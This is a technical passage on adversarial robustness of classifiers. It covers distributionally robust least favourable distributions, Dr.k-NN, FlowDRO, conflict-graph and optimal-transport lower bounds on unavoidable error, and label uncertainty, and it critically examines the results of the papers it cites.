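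$$\mathcal{P}_k = \{(1-\epsilon_k)\,p_k + \epsilon_k f\}.$$

The ordinary test uses the likelihood ratio $p_2(x)/p_1(x)$, which is large when $x$ is more typical of class 2. Under Huber's least favourable distributions, this ratio stays between two fixed limits, so one extreme observation can't determine the result of a test that combines many.

Huber assumed the densities $p_k$ were known, but in practice we have only a sample. Xie and colleagues show that his LFDs then become uninformative. Each class keeps a share $1-\epsilon_k$ of its mass on its own points and spreads the rest evenly over the other class's points, however far away they are. In the six-point example with $\epsilon = 0.1$, every point has a mass of 0.3 from its own class and 0.033 from the other, so the point at 0 looks as fragile as the point at 4.

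Another common choice, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, has a different problem. It lets the opponent reweight a class's existing points but not put mass elsewhere, so two classes that share no points could never overlap.

The Wasserstein distance avoids both problems because it multiplies the mass moved by how far it moves. Moving a mass of 0.1 by 3 units contributes 0.3, so the opponent can put mass anywhere, but sending it farther contributes more.

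### The program behind Dr.k-NN

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Weighted k-Nearest Neighbors*, use this idea to build a classifier for tasks with only a few labelled examples. They call it Dr.k-NN. Let $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ be the embeddings of all the training points, and let $\hat P_m$ be the distribution that gives equal mass to each point of class $m$. The *Wasserstein uncertainty set* of that class is

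$$\mathcal{P}_m = \{P : W(P, \hat P_m) \le \theta_m\},$$

where $\theta_m$ is the class's budget and $P$ may put mass only on the $n$ training embeddings. $W$ is the average-distance version, so the opponent can spend the whole budget on a few points.

Suppose the opponent has chosen a distribution for each of the $M$ classes, with mass $p_m^i$ on point $i$. A classifier that may guess at random assigns class $m$ to that point with probability $\pi_m^i$. Its total error, the sum of the error rates of the classes, is

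$$\sum_{m}\sum_i p_m^i\,(1-\pi_m^i) = M - \sum_i \sum_m p_m^i\,\pi_m^i.$$

The best classifier always picks the class with the most mass at each point, which leaves an error of $M - \sum_i \max_m p_m^i$. The opponent wants this error to be as large as possible and therefore makes the sum as small as possible:

$$\min_{p,\,\gamma}\ \sum_{i=1}^n \max_{m}\, p_m^i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i,j}\gamma_m^{ij}\,\|z_i - z_j\| \le \theta_m,\quad \sum_i \gamma_m^{ij} = \hat P_m(z_j),\quad \sum_j \gamma_m^{ij} = p_m^i.$$

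Here $\gamma_m^{ij} \ge 0$ is the mass of class $m$ that moves from point $j$ to point $i$. The first constraint limits the transport cost, and the other two conserve mass. The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the exact optimum. In this derivation the classifier is chosen after the shift, but Zhu, Xie and colleagues prove that the worst-case error is the same if the classifier is chosen first.

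With two classes, the worst-case error equals $\sum_i \min\{p_A^i, p_B^i\}$, the discrete counterpart of the overlap coefficient. The LFDs are therefore the most overlapping pair of distributions within the budgets.

Rival mass collects on fragile points because they take the least movement to overlap. To create overlap, the opponent has to move mass from class A and mass from class B to the same place, and the combined distance moved is at least the distance between their starting points. The opponent therefore starts with the closest pairs of points with different labels.

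However, the program contains no head, so it finds points near the other class's data, which may not be the points nearest to a trained boundary. If the head in the six-point example had its threshold at 4.1 instead of 4.5, the point at 4 would be nine times closer to the threshold than the point at 5, but the LFDs would still treat the two alike.

### A budget of 0.1 on the six points

Each point starts with a mass of 1/3 from its own class, and each class has a budget of 0.1. The closest pair with different labels is 4 and 5, one unit apart, so each class can move a mass of 0.1 from its point in that pair to the other.

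| Embedding | Class A before | Class B before | Class A after | Class B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.1 | 0.233 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |

The sum of the largest masses falls from 2 to 1.8, so the worst-case total error rises from 0 to 0.2, or 10% for each class. The other four points don't change. Huber's contamination with $\epsilon = 0.1$ gives the same total error but spreads it evenly over all six points, so only the transport version produces a ranking.

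Zhu, Xie and colleagues also prove that the worst-case error has a second form. It equals

$$\min_{\pi}\ \sum_m \Big( \text{error of } \pi \text{ on class } m + \theta_m \,\mathrm{Lip}(\pi_m)\Big),$$

where $\mathrm{Lip}(\pi_m)$ is the Lipschitz constant of the probability that the classifier gives to class $m$, measured between training points. In the example, a classifier with no training errors has to switch from A to B between 4 and 5. Its probabilities change by 1 over a distance of 1, and the formula gives $0.1 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.2$, as before. The closest pair sets the worst-case error because the classifier has to change most steeply there.

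### Density plots after the worst-case shift

LFDs are spikes on training points, which makes them hard to read in a plot. The usual remedy is a kernel density estimate that weights each point's bump by its mass:

$$p_m^h(z) = \sum_i p_m^i\, K_h(z - z_i).$$

Here $K_h$ is the kernel with bandwidth $h$. Xie and colleagues drew such a plot for five samples from each of two overlapping Gaussians, with a budget of 0.1 and a bandwidth of 0.3. Zhu, Xie and colleagues drew one for images of the digits 4, 6 and 9 in a two-dimensional embedding. An analyst can compare the plot with one of the original data. Where the classes overlap only after the shift, a small change in the data would make them hard to tell apart.

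The contrast is clear only if the bandwidth is small. These are the overlap coefficients for the six points with Gaussian bumps:

| Bandwidth | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.106 | 0.242 |
| 2 | 0.302 | 0.342 |

At a bandwidth of 0.1, all of the visible overlap comes from the opponent, but at 2, most of it comes from the smoothing. A reader who saw only the second plot could mistake the effect of smoothing for fragility. Listing the masses on each point avoids this problem.

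### What Dr.k-NN achieved with few samples

To classify a new input, Dr.k-NN finds its $k$ nearest training embeddings, adds up their LFD masses for each class, and predicts the class with the largest total. All the mass of a point in the middle of its class counts towards that class, while part of the mass of a point like the one at 4 counts towards the other class. This limits the damage from an odd training example. Zhu, Xie and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a Komondor, a dog with a corded coat, dressed up as a mop. If the photograph is one of only three training images, an ordinary distance-weighted vote may classify a real mop as a dog.

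The experiments compared Dr.k-NN with ordinary nearest-neighbour methods and several networks designed for small samples. They used two medical datasets and small subsets of four image datasets, with two to five classes and five to ten training examples per class. A small network with one convolutional layer produced 400-dimensional embeddings, and each test was repeated ten times.

The paper's text claims that Dr.k-NN had the best average accuracy on all datasets. Its table shows this in 15 of 20 settings. The exceptions are:

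| Task | Examples per class | Dr.k-NN | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini ImageNet, five classes | 5 | 30.6% | 49.0% |
| | 10 | 35.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, five classes | 5 | 30.9% | 49.2% |
| | 10 | 31.1% | 49.4% |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters), two classes | 5 | 76.5% | 76.9% |

The Omniglot gap is negligible, but the other four are large. In those four, the best alternative was an unweighted vote on the embeddings that Dr.k-NN learned. If both methods used the same embeddings, the LFD weights must have caused Dr.k-NN's worse performance.

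Many of the wins are also small. Zhu, Xie and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals below 8 percentage points, and only one win, on two-class MNIST with ten examples per class, is larger than that. The lung cancer data cover only 32 patients, so training on eight from each of the three classes leaves eight for testing.

The network learns its embeddings and the LFDs together by following the gradient of $\sum_i \max_m p_m^i$. The worst-case error is $M$ minus this sum, so a good encoder should make the sum large. The published algorithm instead makes it small, which would push the classes together. This may be only a sign error in the write-up.

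A shortened version of Dr.k-NN comes closest to a fragility ranking. It scores each training point by the entropy of the robust classifier's class probabilities, which is highest when the classes are equally likely, and keeps only the high-scoring points. On images of the digits 4 and 9, these points lay between the two classes. With about 20% of the training points, the shortened version was less accurate than the full one by 1.6 percentage points on average and by at most 4 percentage points. This suggests that the high-scoring points hold most of the information about the boundary, but Zhu, Xie and colleagues didn't compare them with a random 20%.

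### Voting or smoothing

The smoothed densities can also act as a classifier, by assigning each input to the class with the highest density. Zhu, Xie and colleagues tried this with a Gaussian kernel, and it did worse than Dr.k-NN's vote in all 20 settings. On the lung cancer data, it was right about 37% of the time, while guessing among three classes would give 33%. They found that accuracy depended heavily on the bandwidth and that the best bandwidth could differ between datasets. Voting still did better after they optimised the bandwidth.

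In *Kernel Robust Hypothesis Testing*, Sun and Zou (2022) compared their smoothed test with a Wasserstein robust test and a simpler kernel test, but not with a nearest-neighbour vote. The smoothed test had the lowest error in two of three comparisons and roughly tied for the lowest in the third. These results show that smoothing is a good way to extend LFDs beyond the points that carry them, but voting could still be better.

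The tasks also differ, because Sun and Zou distinguish only two classes and classify a batch of observations that all come from the same class. Pooling evidence across a batch can average out errors that would matter for a single input. Two of their three comparisons used data with three or four coordinates, where smoothing works much better than with 400. When they raised the number of coordinates from 5 to 20 while keeping the classes equally distinguishable, the smoothed test got worse. A vote among neighbours doesn't need a bandwidth, because it uses only the order of the distances.

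Sun and Zou also measure the opponent's budget differently, using the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which compares the average values of smooth functions under two distributions. With a Gaussian kernel, moving mass farther barely increases the MMD once the distance is well beyond the bandwidth. The opponent therefore uses about as much of its budget to move mass to a distant point as to a very distant one, so the LFDs are less informative about which points lie near the other class.

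### Worst cases away from the training points

Dr.k-NN's opponent can put mass only on training points. With two classes, this restriction does not weaken the opponent. If mass from a point $a$ in one class meets equal mass from a point $b$ in the other, the distances they travel add up to at least the distance from $a$ to $b$, and meeting at $a$ or $b$ achieves that minimum. In the six-point example, both classes could instead send a mass of 0.2 to 4.5, which would create the same overlap of 0.2 at a transport cost of 0.1 for each class.

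With three classes, restricting the opponent to the sample points can understate the worst-case error. Suppose each class has a single point and the three points form a triangle with sides of length 1. If the opponent can use only the corners, a small budget $\theta$ per class gives a worst-case total error of $3\theta$. If the opponent can also use the centre, which is 0.577 from each corner, it can move a mass of $\theta/0.577$ there from each class, which raises the error to about $3.46\,\theta$.

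Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, raise two practical objections to LFDs on training points. The first is computing time, because the number of transport variables grows with the square of the number of points. Two classes of 5,000 images need 100 million variables each. The number of coordinates matters much less, since the program uses only the distances between points. The second objection is that the resulting classifier has no defined output for a new input. Xu and colleagues argue that smoothing fills this gap but loses the worst-case guarantee. Xie and colleagues had already found a way to keep the guarantee for two classes, which is to derive upper and lower limits for the classifier's probability at every new input and clip the smoothed result to these limits.

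Xu and colleagues instead look for a continuous LFD with a method called FlowDRO. A neural network learns a map $T$ that moves every possible input, so it also applies to inputs outside the training set. Unlike Dr.k-NN's program, FlowDRO attacks a fixed classifier. It replaces the budget with a price on squared distance, so the ideal map sends an input $x$ to

$$T(x) = \arg\max_v \Big[\ell(v) - \frac{\|v - x\|^2}{2\gamma}\Big],$$

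where $\ell$ is the classifier's loss and a larger $\gamma$ means a lower price.

If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, this form flips points in order of their minimum perturbation as $\gamma$ rises. Moving a correctly classified point to the boundary, at distance $r$, adds 1 to the loss and incurs a penalty of $r^2/(2\gamma)$, so it is worthwhile only if $r^2/(2\gamma) < 1$. In the six-point example, the points at 4 and 5 flip once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.125, those at 1 and 8 once it exceeds 6.125, and those at 0 and 9 once it exceeds 10.125.

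Real networks use a loss that keeps growing as the model becomes more confidently wrong, so the opponent may use part of its perturbation budget on inputs whose predicted labels it has already changed. This seems to have happened in a CIFAR-10 experiment in which Xu and colleagues trained FlowDRO against a standard classifier and compared it with PGD at the same average squared perturbation.

| Attack | Accuracy | Average loss |
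|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 2.0 |
| PGD, $L_2$ | 61.4% | 6.2 |
| PGD, $L_\infty$ | 41.6% | 10.5 |
| FlowDRO | 24.2% | 32.3 |

FlowDRO lowered accuracy the most, but it raised the loss by a far larger factor. If the correctly classified images contributed little to the loss, the misclassified ones had an average loss of about 43, far more than misclassification requires. The distance FlowDRO moves an image is therefore a poor estimate of the smallest perturbation that would make the model misclassify it.

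The comparison also favours FlowDRO because FlowDRO can pool its budget across images, while PGD has the same limit for every image. Xu and colleagues prove that pooling raises the average loss at least as much as a fixed limit per image. The PGD baselines may also have been weak, since a strong attack usually removes nearly all of an undefended network's accuracy unless the budget is very small.

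A more relevant comparison here is with discrete LFDs, which are supported on training points. For images of the digits 0 and 8, with samples of 200 and 500 images, FlowDRO found distributions that lowered a classifier's accuracy more than the discrete LFDs did, for the same or a smaller budget.

*Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trains the classifier and the worst-case map together. An earlier approach solves a separate optimisation problem for every training point at every step. The new method instead takes one gradient step for the points and one for the classifier, then trains a second network to reproduce the points' movements. On a small regression problem, the new method needed 751 gradient evaluations, compared with 1,078 for the earlier approach. Once trained, the second network can move a new input without further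 optimisation.

Both methods measure distance in the latent space of a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short vectors and reconstructs them. FlowDRO used 192 coordinates for CIFAR-10, and Cheng and colleagues used 32 for MNIST and 256 for CIFAR-10. Measuring distance this way makes large changes look natural, but the latent space isn't the embedding of the classifier under test, so a short move in one may be a long move in the other.

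Cheng and colleagues' evidence is mostly convergence plots and sample images. The plots show that training settles down, but not that the result is close to the true worst case. For the MNIST images, they chose the test digit in each class that changed the most. These digits gradually turn into what looks like another class, and Cheng and colleagues regard this as a sign of meaningful change. It is also a problem for measuring fragility, because the method keeps the original label and so counts a classifier as wrong if it answers "9" for a 4 that has become a 9.

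### How the budget changes the ranking

The budget determines how many points the opponent can contest. In the six-point example, the opponent uses the first 1/6 of budget per class entirely on the pair at 4 and 5, after which each of those points holds equal mass from the two classes. The opponent then uses additional budget to move the mass at 1 and 8 and, after a total of 4/3 per class, the mass at 0 and 9. At 17/6 (about 2.83), the opponent can make the two classes identical, and no classifier can do better than guessing.

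At larger budgets, the mass on each point no longer ranks the points reliably, because several solutions can be equally bad. With a budget of 0.5, one optimal solution puts 0.048 of class B's mass on the point at 1, while another puts none there and has the mass from 1 and 8 meet at 4 and 5 instead. The same ambiguity occurs in an example from Xie and colleagues, where one class has a point at −2, the other has points at 1 and 3, and both budgets are 1. Their LFDs move 0.03 of the first class's mass to the point at 3, but an equally bad pair moves 1/3 of it to the point at 1 and none to 3.

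In each row below, the Lipschitz formula gives a unique robust classifier, so the classifier can separate points where the masses of the least favourable distributions are ambiguous.

| Budget per class | Worst-case total error | Own-class probability at 4 and 5 | At 1 and 8 | At 0 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 1 |

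At a budget of 0.1, the masses of the least favourable distributions identify the points at 4 and 5, but the probabilities don't. At a budget of 2, the probabilities rank all three pairs. An analyst should therefore solve the program at several budgets and record when each point first becomes contested.

The budget also has to match the scale of the embedding. If the encoder multiplied every embedding by ten, a budget of 0.1 would create an overlap of 0.02 instead of 0.2. Two encoders are comparable only if the budget is the same fraction of a typical distance in each embedding.

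Zhu, Xie and colleagues choose the budget by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that gives the highest accuracy on held-out data. This suits a classifier, but the most accurate budget may be so small that it leaves most points tied.

Another rule, from Xie and colleagues' theory, is to use the smallest budget that includes a pair of distributions with the same best classifier as the true distributions. They bound this budget by the transport cost of moving each sample on the wrong side of the true boundary to the nearest sample of the other class on that side. If the true boundary in the six-point example were at 3, only the point at 4 would be on the wrong side, and the bound would be $\tfrac13 \times 1 \approx 0.33$.

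Nobody knows the true boundary in practice, so Xie and colleagues work out how the bound shrinks as the sample grows. It falls in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ samples in $d$ dimensions, so halving the bound takes four times as many samples in two dimensions and $2^{400}$ times as many in 400.

Under the corresponding rule for MMD, the budget shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ in any number of dimensions, which Sun and Zou consider a major advantage. The rule is still too loose for very small samples. With five samples, a kernel whose values lie between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence, their formula gives a budget of 1.73. No two distributions are more than $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ apart under such a kernel, so this budget allows every possible distribution. Sun and Zou used cross-validation in their own experiments with five images per class, and they recommend combining it with the formula to avoid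 overly cautious budgets.

*Robust satisficing* removes the need to choose a budget. The analyst sets a target error and looks for the smallest number $k$ such that, for every shifted distribution, the error exceeds the target by at most $k$ times the distance of the shift. *Fragility-aware Classification* (2025) defines a *fragility index* within this framework to capture the risk of confident mistakes. A low value means performance degrades slowly as the data shift.

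A simpler version that counts errors works on the six points. For class A, with a threshold of 4.5 and a target of zero errors, the shortest move that creates errors takes mass from 4 across the threshold, a distance of 0.5, so $k = 2$. This equals the attackability score of the point at 4, because the index depends only on the most fragile point when the target is zero. If the target allows a third of the class to fail, the opponent gains nothing until it has moved all the mass at 4 and starts on the point at 1, and $k$ falls to 0.25. Repeating the calculation for every pair of classes would show which pairs a small shift confuses first.

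## Points that no classifier can protect

A model can make a fragile point safer by moving its decision boundary away from that point, but this may bring the boundary closer to a point of another class. If an adversary can move every point by up to $\epsilon$, the positions and labels of the data can make some errors unavoidable for any model.

### Collisions and the conflict graph

Suppose $x$ belongs to class A, $x'$ belongs to class B, and some input $v$ lies within $\epsilon$ of both. An attacker can turn either point into $v$. The classifier assigns $v$ a single label, so it fails on at least one of the two points. Such a $v$ exists if the points are at most $2\epsilon$ apart, because their midpoint is then within $\epsilon$ of both.

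The argument doesn't determine which point fails. A model that always answers A protects every member of class A, however close class B comes. But if a classifier gets both points right, their minimum perturbations obey

$$r(x) + r(x') \le \|x - x'\|,$$

so beyond a certain level, extra robustness for one point comes at the expense of the other.

In a *conflict graph* of the dataset, a line joins any two points of different classes that are at most $2\epsilon$ apart. A *matching* is a set of lines that share no points. Each line in a matching forces a separate error, so the number of lines in the largest matching is a lower bound on the number of unavoidable errors in the dataset.

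With two classes this bound is exact. By the König–Egerváry theorem, the largest matching has as many lines as the smallest set of points that touches every line. No two points outside that set conflict, so a classifier can protect all of them by assigning the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around each one to that point's class.

For the six points, with the budget in the embedding, this gives:

| Budget | Pairs in conflict | Largest matching | Least share that fails |
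|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4–5 | 4–5 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 4–5, 4–8, 1–5 | 4–8, 1–5 | 1/3 |
| 3.5 | the same three, and 0–5, 4–9, 1–8 | 0–5, 1–8, 4–9 | 1/2 |

At a budget of 2, a threshold of 4.5 gives the minimum of two failures, the points at 4 and 5. Thresholds of 2.5 and 6.5 also give two failures, the first at 1 and 4 and the second at 5 and 8. The best classifiers can therefore fail on different points. To rank the points, it is again better to record the budget at which each one first enters a conflict, which is half the distance to the nearest point of another class. This is 0.5 for the points at 4 and 5, 2 for those at 1 and 8, and 2.5 for those at 0 and 9.

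The graph also helps distinguish failures caused by the model from those the data make unavoidable. At a budget of 1, the only conflict is still between the points at 4 and 5, so one failure is unavoidable, but the threshold at 4.5 leaves both points vulnerable. Moving the threshold to 5.5 would protect the point at 4.

### The same bound as a transport problem

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, extend the argument from finite samples to any two equally common classes. They pair the mass of one class with the mass of the other, at a cost of 0 for two points that can meet within the budget and 1 for two that can't. If $C$ is the lowest average cost of such a pairing, the lowest error that any classifier can reach under attack is

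$$\frac{1 - C}{2}.$$

In the six-point example with a budget of 2, two of the three pairs have zero cost, so $C = 1/3$ and the least error is $1/3$, as before. Here each point has its own budget, whereas the opponent who chose the least favourable distributions could divide one budget among all the points.

For two Gaussian classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance, Bhagoji and colleagues solve the problem exactly and prove that a linear classifier is optimal. Under an $L_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, with independent features of variance 1, the attacker can reduce each feature's mean by $\epsilon$, which makes any feature with a mean of at most $\epsilon$ useless. If one feature has a mean of 1 and a hundred have a mean of 0.1, the best classifier for clean data uses them all and has an error of 7.9%. An attack with $\epsilon = 0.1$ makes the hundred weak features useless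 and raises the least possible error to $\Phi(-0.9) = 18.4\%$. The classifier that was best on clean data has an error of 26.2% under the same attack. The classifier that is best under attack uses only the strong feature, so its error on clean data is higher, at 15.9%.

### Three or more classes

With three classes, checking only pairs of points can underestimate the failure rate. For example, if the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1 hold one point from each class, a perturbation budget of 0.55 lets any two points reach the same place, but not all three. A classifier that can guess at random can then choose evenly between the two classes wherever their points meet, so it fails half the time. With a budget of 0.6, all three points can reach the centre. The classifier must then guess among three classes there, and the failure rate rises to 2/3.

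*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) represents such groups as a *conflict hypergraph*, in which one edge can join more than two points. Independently, García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, derived an equivalent transport problem with one distribution per class. On a finite dataset, both lead to a linear program. Let $p_i$ be the mass of point $i$, and let $G$ run over all single points and all groups of points from different classes that can meet within the budget. The least possible error is

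$$1 - \min_{w \ge 0} \sum_G w_G \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{G \ni i} w_G = p_i \ \text{ for every point } i.$$

The weight $w_G$ is the mass that the attacker takes from each point in group $G$ and merges. A classifier can get at most one member of a merged group right, so the attacker minimizes the total weight needed to cover all the mass. In the triangle, each point has a mass of 1/3. At a budget of 0.55, each of the three pairs gets a weight of 1/6, for a total of 1/2. At 0.6, the attacker puts a weight of 1/3 on the triple, so the error is 2/3.

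The number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of classes. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) therefore leaves out groups above a chosen size. This can only lower the computed error, so the result is still a valid lower bound. In the triangle, allowing only pairs would give a lower bound of 1/2 at every budget of 0.5 or more.

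### How many collisions real images have

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the two-class bound for classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 2,000 training images from each class. In $L_\infty$ the bound was zero at almost every budget they tried. It jumped to 1/2 at a budget of 0.5 because pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a plain grey image lies within 0.5 of every image.

A bound of zero at a budget $\epsilon$ also means that every sampled image of one class is more than $2\epsilon$ from every sampled image of the other. Common $L_\infty$ budgets are 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and $8/255 \approx 0.03$ for CIFAR-10, so the distance between these classes is usually much larger than an attacker can cover.

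In $L_2$, collisions do appear as the budget grows, but robust training fails at budgets well below those where collisions could explain it. Bhagoji and colleagues found that training networks against attacks stopped converging beyond budgets of 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. The gap between the trained networks and the bound was widest for CIFAR-10, although its two classes were the best separated.

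García Trillos and colleagues used all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 100 images each. Allowing groups of three instead of only pairs made almost no difference when the lowest possible error was below 30%. On a smaller problem with four classes, where they could also solve the full program, pairs alone nearly always gave the exact answer in that range. Larger groups matter only when the perturbation budget is so large that no classifier could be very useful.

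A sample tends to understate the unavoidable error because the best classifier for 200 particular images can fit its boundary around them. On average, its error is no higher than that of the best classifier for the whole population. More images could reveal closer pairs, so a bound of zero on a sample doesn't prove that a robust classifier exists for new images. Still, the standard CIFAR-10 network that Wang and colleagues tested had an adversarial example within 16/255 for every image it classified correctly. Collisions between images are unlikely to explain so many failures, so the model is probably the main cause.

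### Collisions that the encoder creates

The head sees only the embedding, so two different altered inputs collide if they have the same embedding. A pair of points conflicts for every possible head if there are inputs $v$ and $v'$ with

$$\|v - x\| \le \epsilon, \qquad \|v' - x'\| \le \epsilon, \qquad g(v) = g(v').$$

Any conflict between the inputs themselves remains, since we can take $v = v'$. An encoder can therefore add conflicts but cannot remove them. In the extreme case, if an encoder gives every input the same embedding, any two points of different classes conflict at a budget of zero.

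The earlier encoder $z = 0.56u + 1.92t$ shows a milder case. With $t = 0$, the inputs behind the embeddings 4 and 5 are 1.79 apart, so a classifier applied directly to the inputs can protect both up to a budget of 0.89. But an input change of 0.25 can move either embedding to 4.5, so no head can protect both points at that budget or above, even though the two altered inputs are still far apart.

The Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how many conflicts an encoder can add, because two points whose embeddings are more than $2L\epsilon$ apart can't collide. Closer points may still be safe. To prove a collision, the analyst has to find the inputs $v$ and $v'$. A conflict graph drawn from embedding distances alone, like the one for the six points, doesn't provide them.

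### Representation vulnerability

Searching for collisions pair by pair is slow, so Zhu and colleagues, in their work on robust representations, measure the damage for the encoder as a whole. They use *mutual information*, $I(X; g(X))$, which measures how much the embedding reveals about the input and is zero if it reveals nothing. The *representation vulnerability* of an encoder is the most information that an attacker can destroy:

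$$\mathrm{RV}_\epsilon(g) = \sup_{W_\infty(\mu',\,\mu) \le \epsilon} \big[\, I(X; g(X)) - I(X'; g(X')) \,\big],$$

where $X$ follows the data distribution $\mu$ and $X'$ follows the altered one, $\mu'$. The definition needs no labels, and multiplying the embedding by a constant doesn't change it.

Let $J$ be the information that survives the worst attack, $I(X; g(X)) - \mathrm{RV}_\epsilon(g)$. If there are $K$ equally common classes, Zhu and colleagues prove that every head on this encoder has an adversarial risk of at least

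$$1 - \frac{J + \log 2}{\log K}.$$

Among the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks tested, the highest value of $J$ was 1.08, so the formula caps accuracy under attack at $(1.08 + 0.69)/2.30 = 77\%$. The measured accuracy of these networks under attack was about 50%. For standard networks, $J$ was close to zero, so the cap was about 30%, but their measured accuracy under attack was close to zero.

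With ten classes, the cap can't fall below 30%, even if the embedding carries no information and the head can only guess. With two classes, it never falls below 100%, so it would be useless for the six points.

The measured values also look too low. Without an attack, the same formula limits accuracy on clean images. Zhu and colleagues report at most 1.25 units of information for standard networks on these images, which would cap accuracy at 84.4%, but one of their simple standard networks reached 86.3%. They estimate mutual information by training a second network, which can miss some of the information, so the 77% cap could be too strict.

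Their training experiments give more direct evidence that the encoder matters. They trained encoders without labels, then trained a small two-layer head on each one against attacks of size 8/255. With an ordinary encoder, the classifier got 15.1% of CIFAR-10 images right under attack and 29.8% of clean images. With an encoder trained to keep $J$ high, it got 31.5% right under attack and 52.3% of clean images. Training doesn't find the best head, so a better one might exist for the ordinary encoder, but both heads had the same design and the same kind of training.

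### Robust classes occupy little space

Some theorems imply that adversarial examples are unavoidable for certain data. They rely on *concentration of measure*, which means that almost all of the probability lies in or near any region that contains a modest share of it. For example, inputs with 3,072 independent standard Gaussian coordinates typically have a length of about 55. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of these inputs, at least 95% of them are within distance 4 of an input it gets wrong.

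Real images need not behave like this. Pal and colleagues' localisation theorem shows that a robust classifier exists only if each class concentrates on a small region. "Concentrates" here means that the probability stays in a small part of the space, which is nearly the opposite of the earlier sense, in which it is close to everything.

A short calculation for two classes shows why volume matters. Let all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, and let $S_A$ and $S_B$ be the regions where a classifier correctly withstands every change up to $\epsilon$. Any $a$ in $S_A$ and $b$ in $S_B$ are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, so their midpoint satisfies

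$$\Big\|\frac{a+b}{2}\Big\|^2 = \frac{\|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2}{2} - \frac{\|a-b\|^2}{4} \le 1 - \epsilon^2.$$

All the midpoints therefore lie in a slightly smaller ball. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, they fill at least as much volume as the smaller of the two regions, so that region can take up at most a share $(1-\epsilon^2)^{n/2}$ of the original ball. With 3,072 dimensions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is about one part in five million. The bound applies only to the smaller region.

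A classifier can protect every point only if the regions are small and the classes are far enough apart. The six points have no volume, but the points at 4 and 5 still conflict at a budget of 0.5.

### Images with uncertain labels

So far every point has had one correct label. If people disagree about an image's label, a classifier can be wrong about it without any attack. The conflict exists even at a perturbation budget of zero, because the same input has two plausible labels.

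Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, measure the disagreement. Let $\eta_j(x)$ be the share of people who choose label $j$ for image $x$, and let $y$ be the label in the dataset. The *label uncertainty* of the image is

$$u(x) = 1 - \eta_y(x) + \max_{j \neq y} \eta_j(x).$$

A point's label uncertainty is 0 if everyone agrees with its label in the dataset, however close it lies to the boundary. It is 1 if another label is equally popular, and 2 if everyone chooses the same other label. If six out of ten people assign the point at 4 to class A and four assign it to class B, its label uncertainty is $1 - 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.8$.

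Zhang and Evans used human labels to score the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. More than 80% scored below 0.1, and about 2% scored above 0.7. (They also count about 400 images above 1.2, which can't be right if only about 200 exceed 0.7.) The images misclassified by the robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard had average scores between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with below 0.1 for the whole test set. As models became more accurate, the average score of their remaining errors rose.

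The same pattern appears under attack. One adversarially trained model was 89.7% accurate on clean images and 59.5% accurate under $L_\infty$ attacks of size 8/255. When Zhang and Evans let it abstain on the 2% of images with the highest label uncertainty, these figures rose to 90.3% and 60.4%. It follows that the model failed under attack on roughly 85% of the removed images, compared with 40.5% of all images.

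But ambiguous images are too rare to explain most of the fragility. The removed images account for only about 4% of the model's failures under attack. Images with a score of 0.1 or more make up less than 20% of the test set, so even if the model failed on all of them, at least half of its failures were on images whose labels people largely agreed on.

Zhang and Evans also use label uncertainty to estimate how robust a realistic classifier could be. They assume that it misclassifies at least 8% of clean images and that its errors have an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17. They then look for the set of errors with the fewest other images within 8/255, since an attacker can exploit that set least. This gives a limit of about 82% accuracy under attack, compared with 90% if they ignore the labels. The best model at the time reached 66%.

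This limit is consistent with the nearly empty conflict graphs, because the graphs apply to any classifier, including a perfect one. A model with fewer clean errors could exceed 82%. A model with 8% errors might too, because Zhang and Evans's greedy search may not find the best set of errors.

Finding ambiguous images takes several human labels per image, which few datasets have. Zhang and Evans tried a method that infers label errors from a model's predicted probabilities, but the errors it flagged didn't match the ones people recognised.

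## Fragile training points and their effect on the model

A developer can correct a training point, drop it or give it more weight. Whether any of these helps depends partly on how much the point affects the model's predictions on other inputs, which the minimum perturbation doesn't measure.

### Fragile points and influential points

A training point is *influential* if removing or altering it and then retraining changes the model's predictions on other points. Fragility depends only on the trained classifier, while influence also depends on how that classifier was trained.

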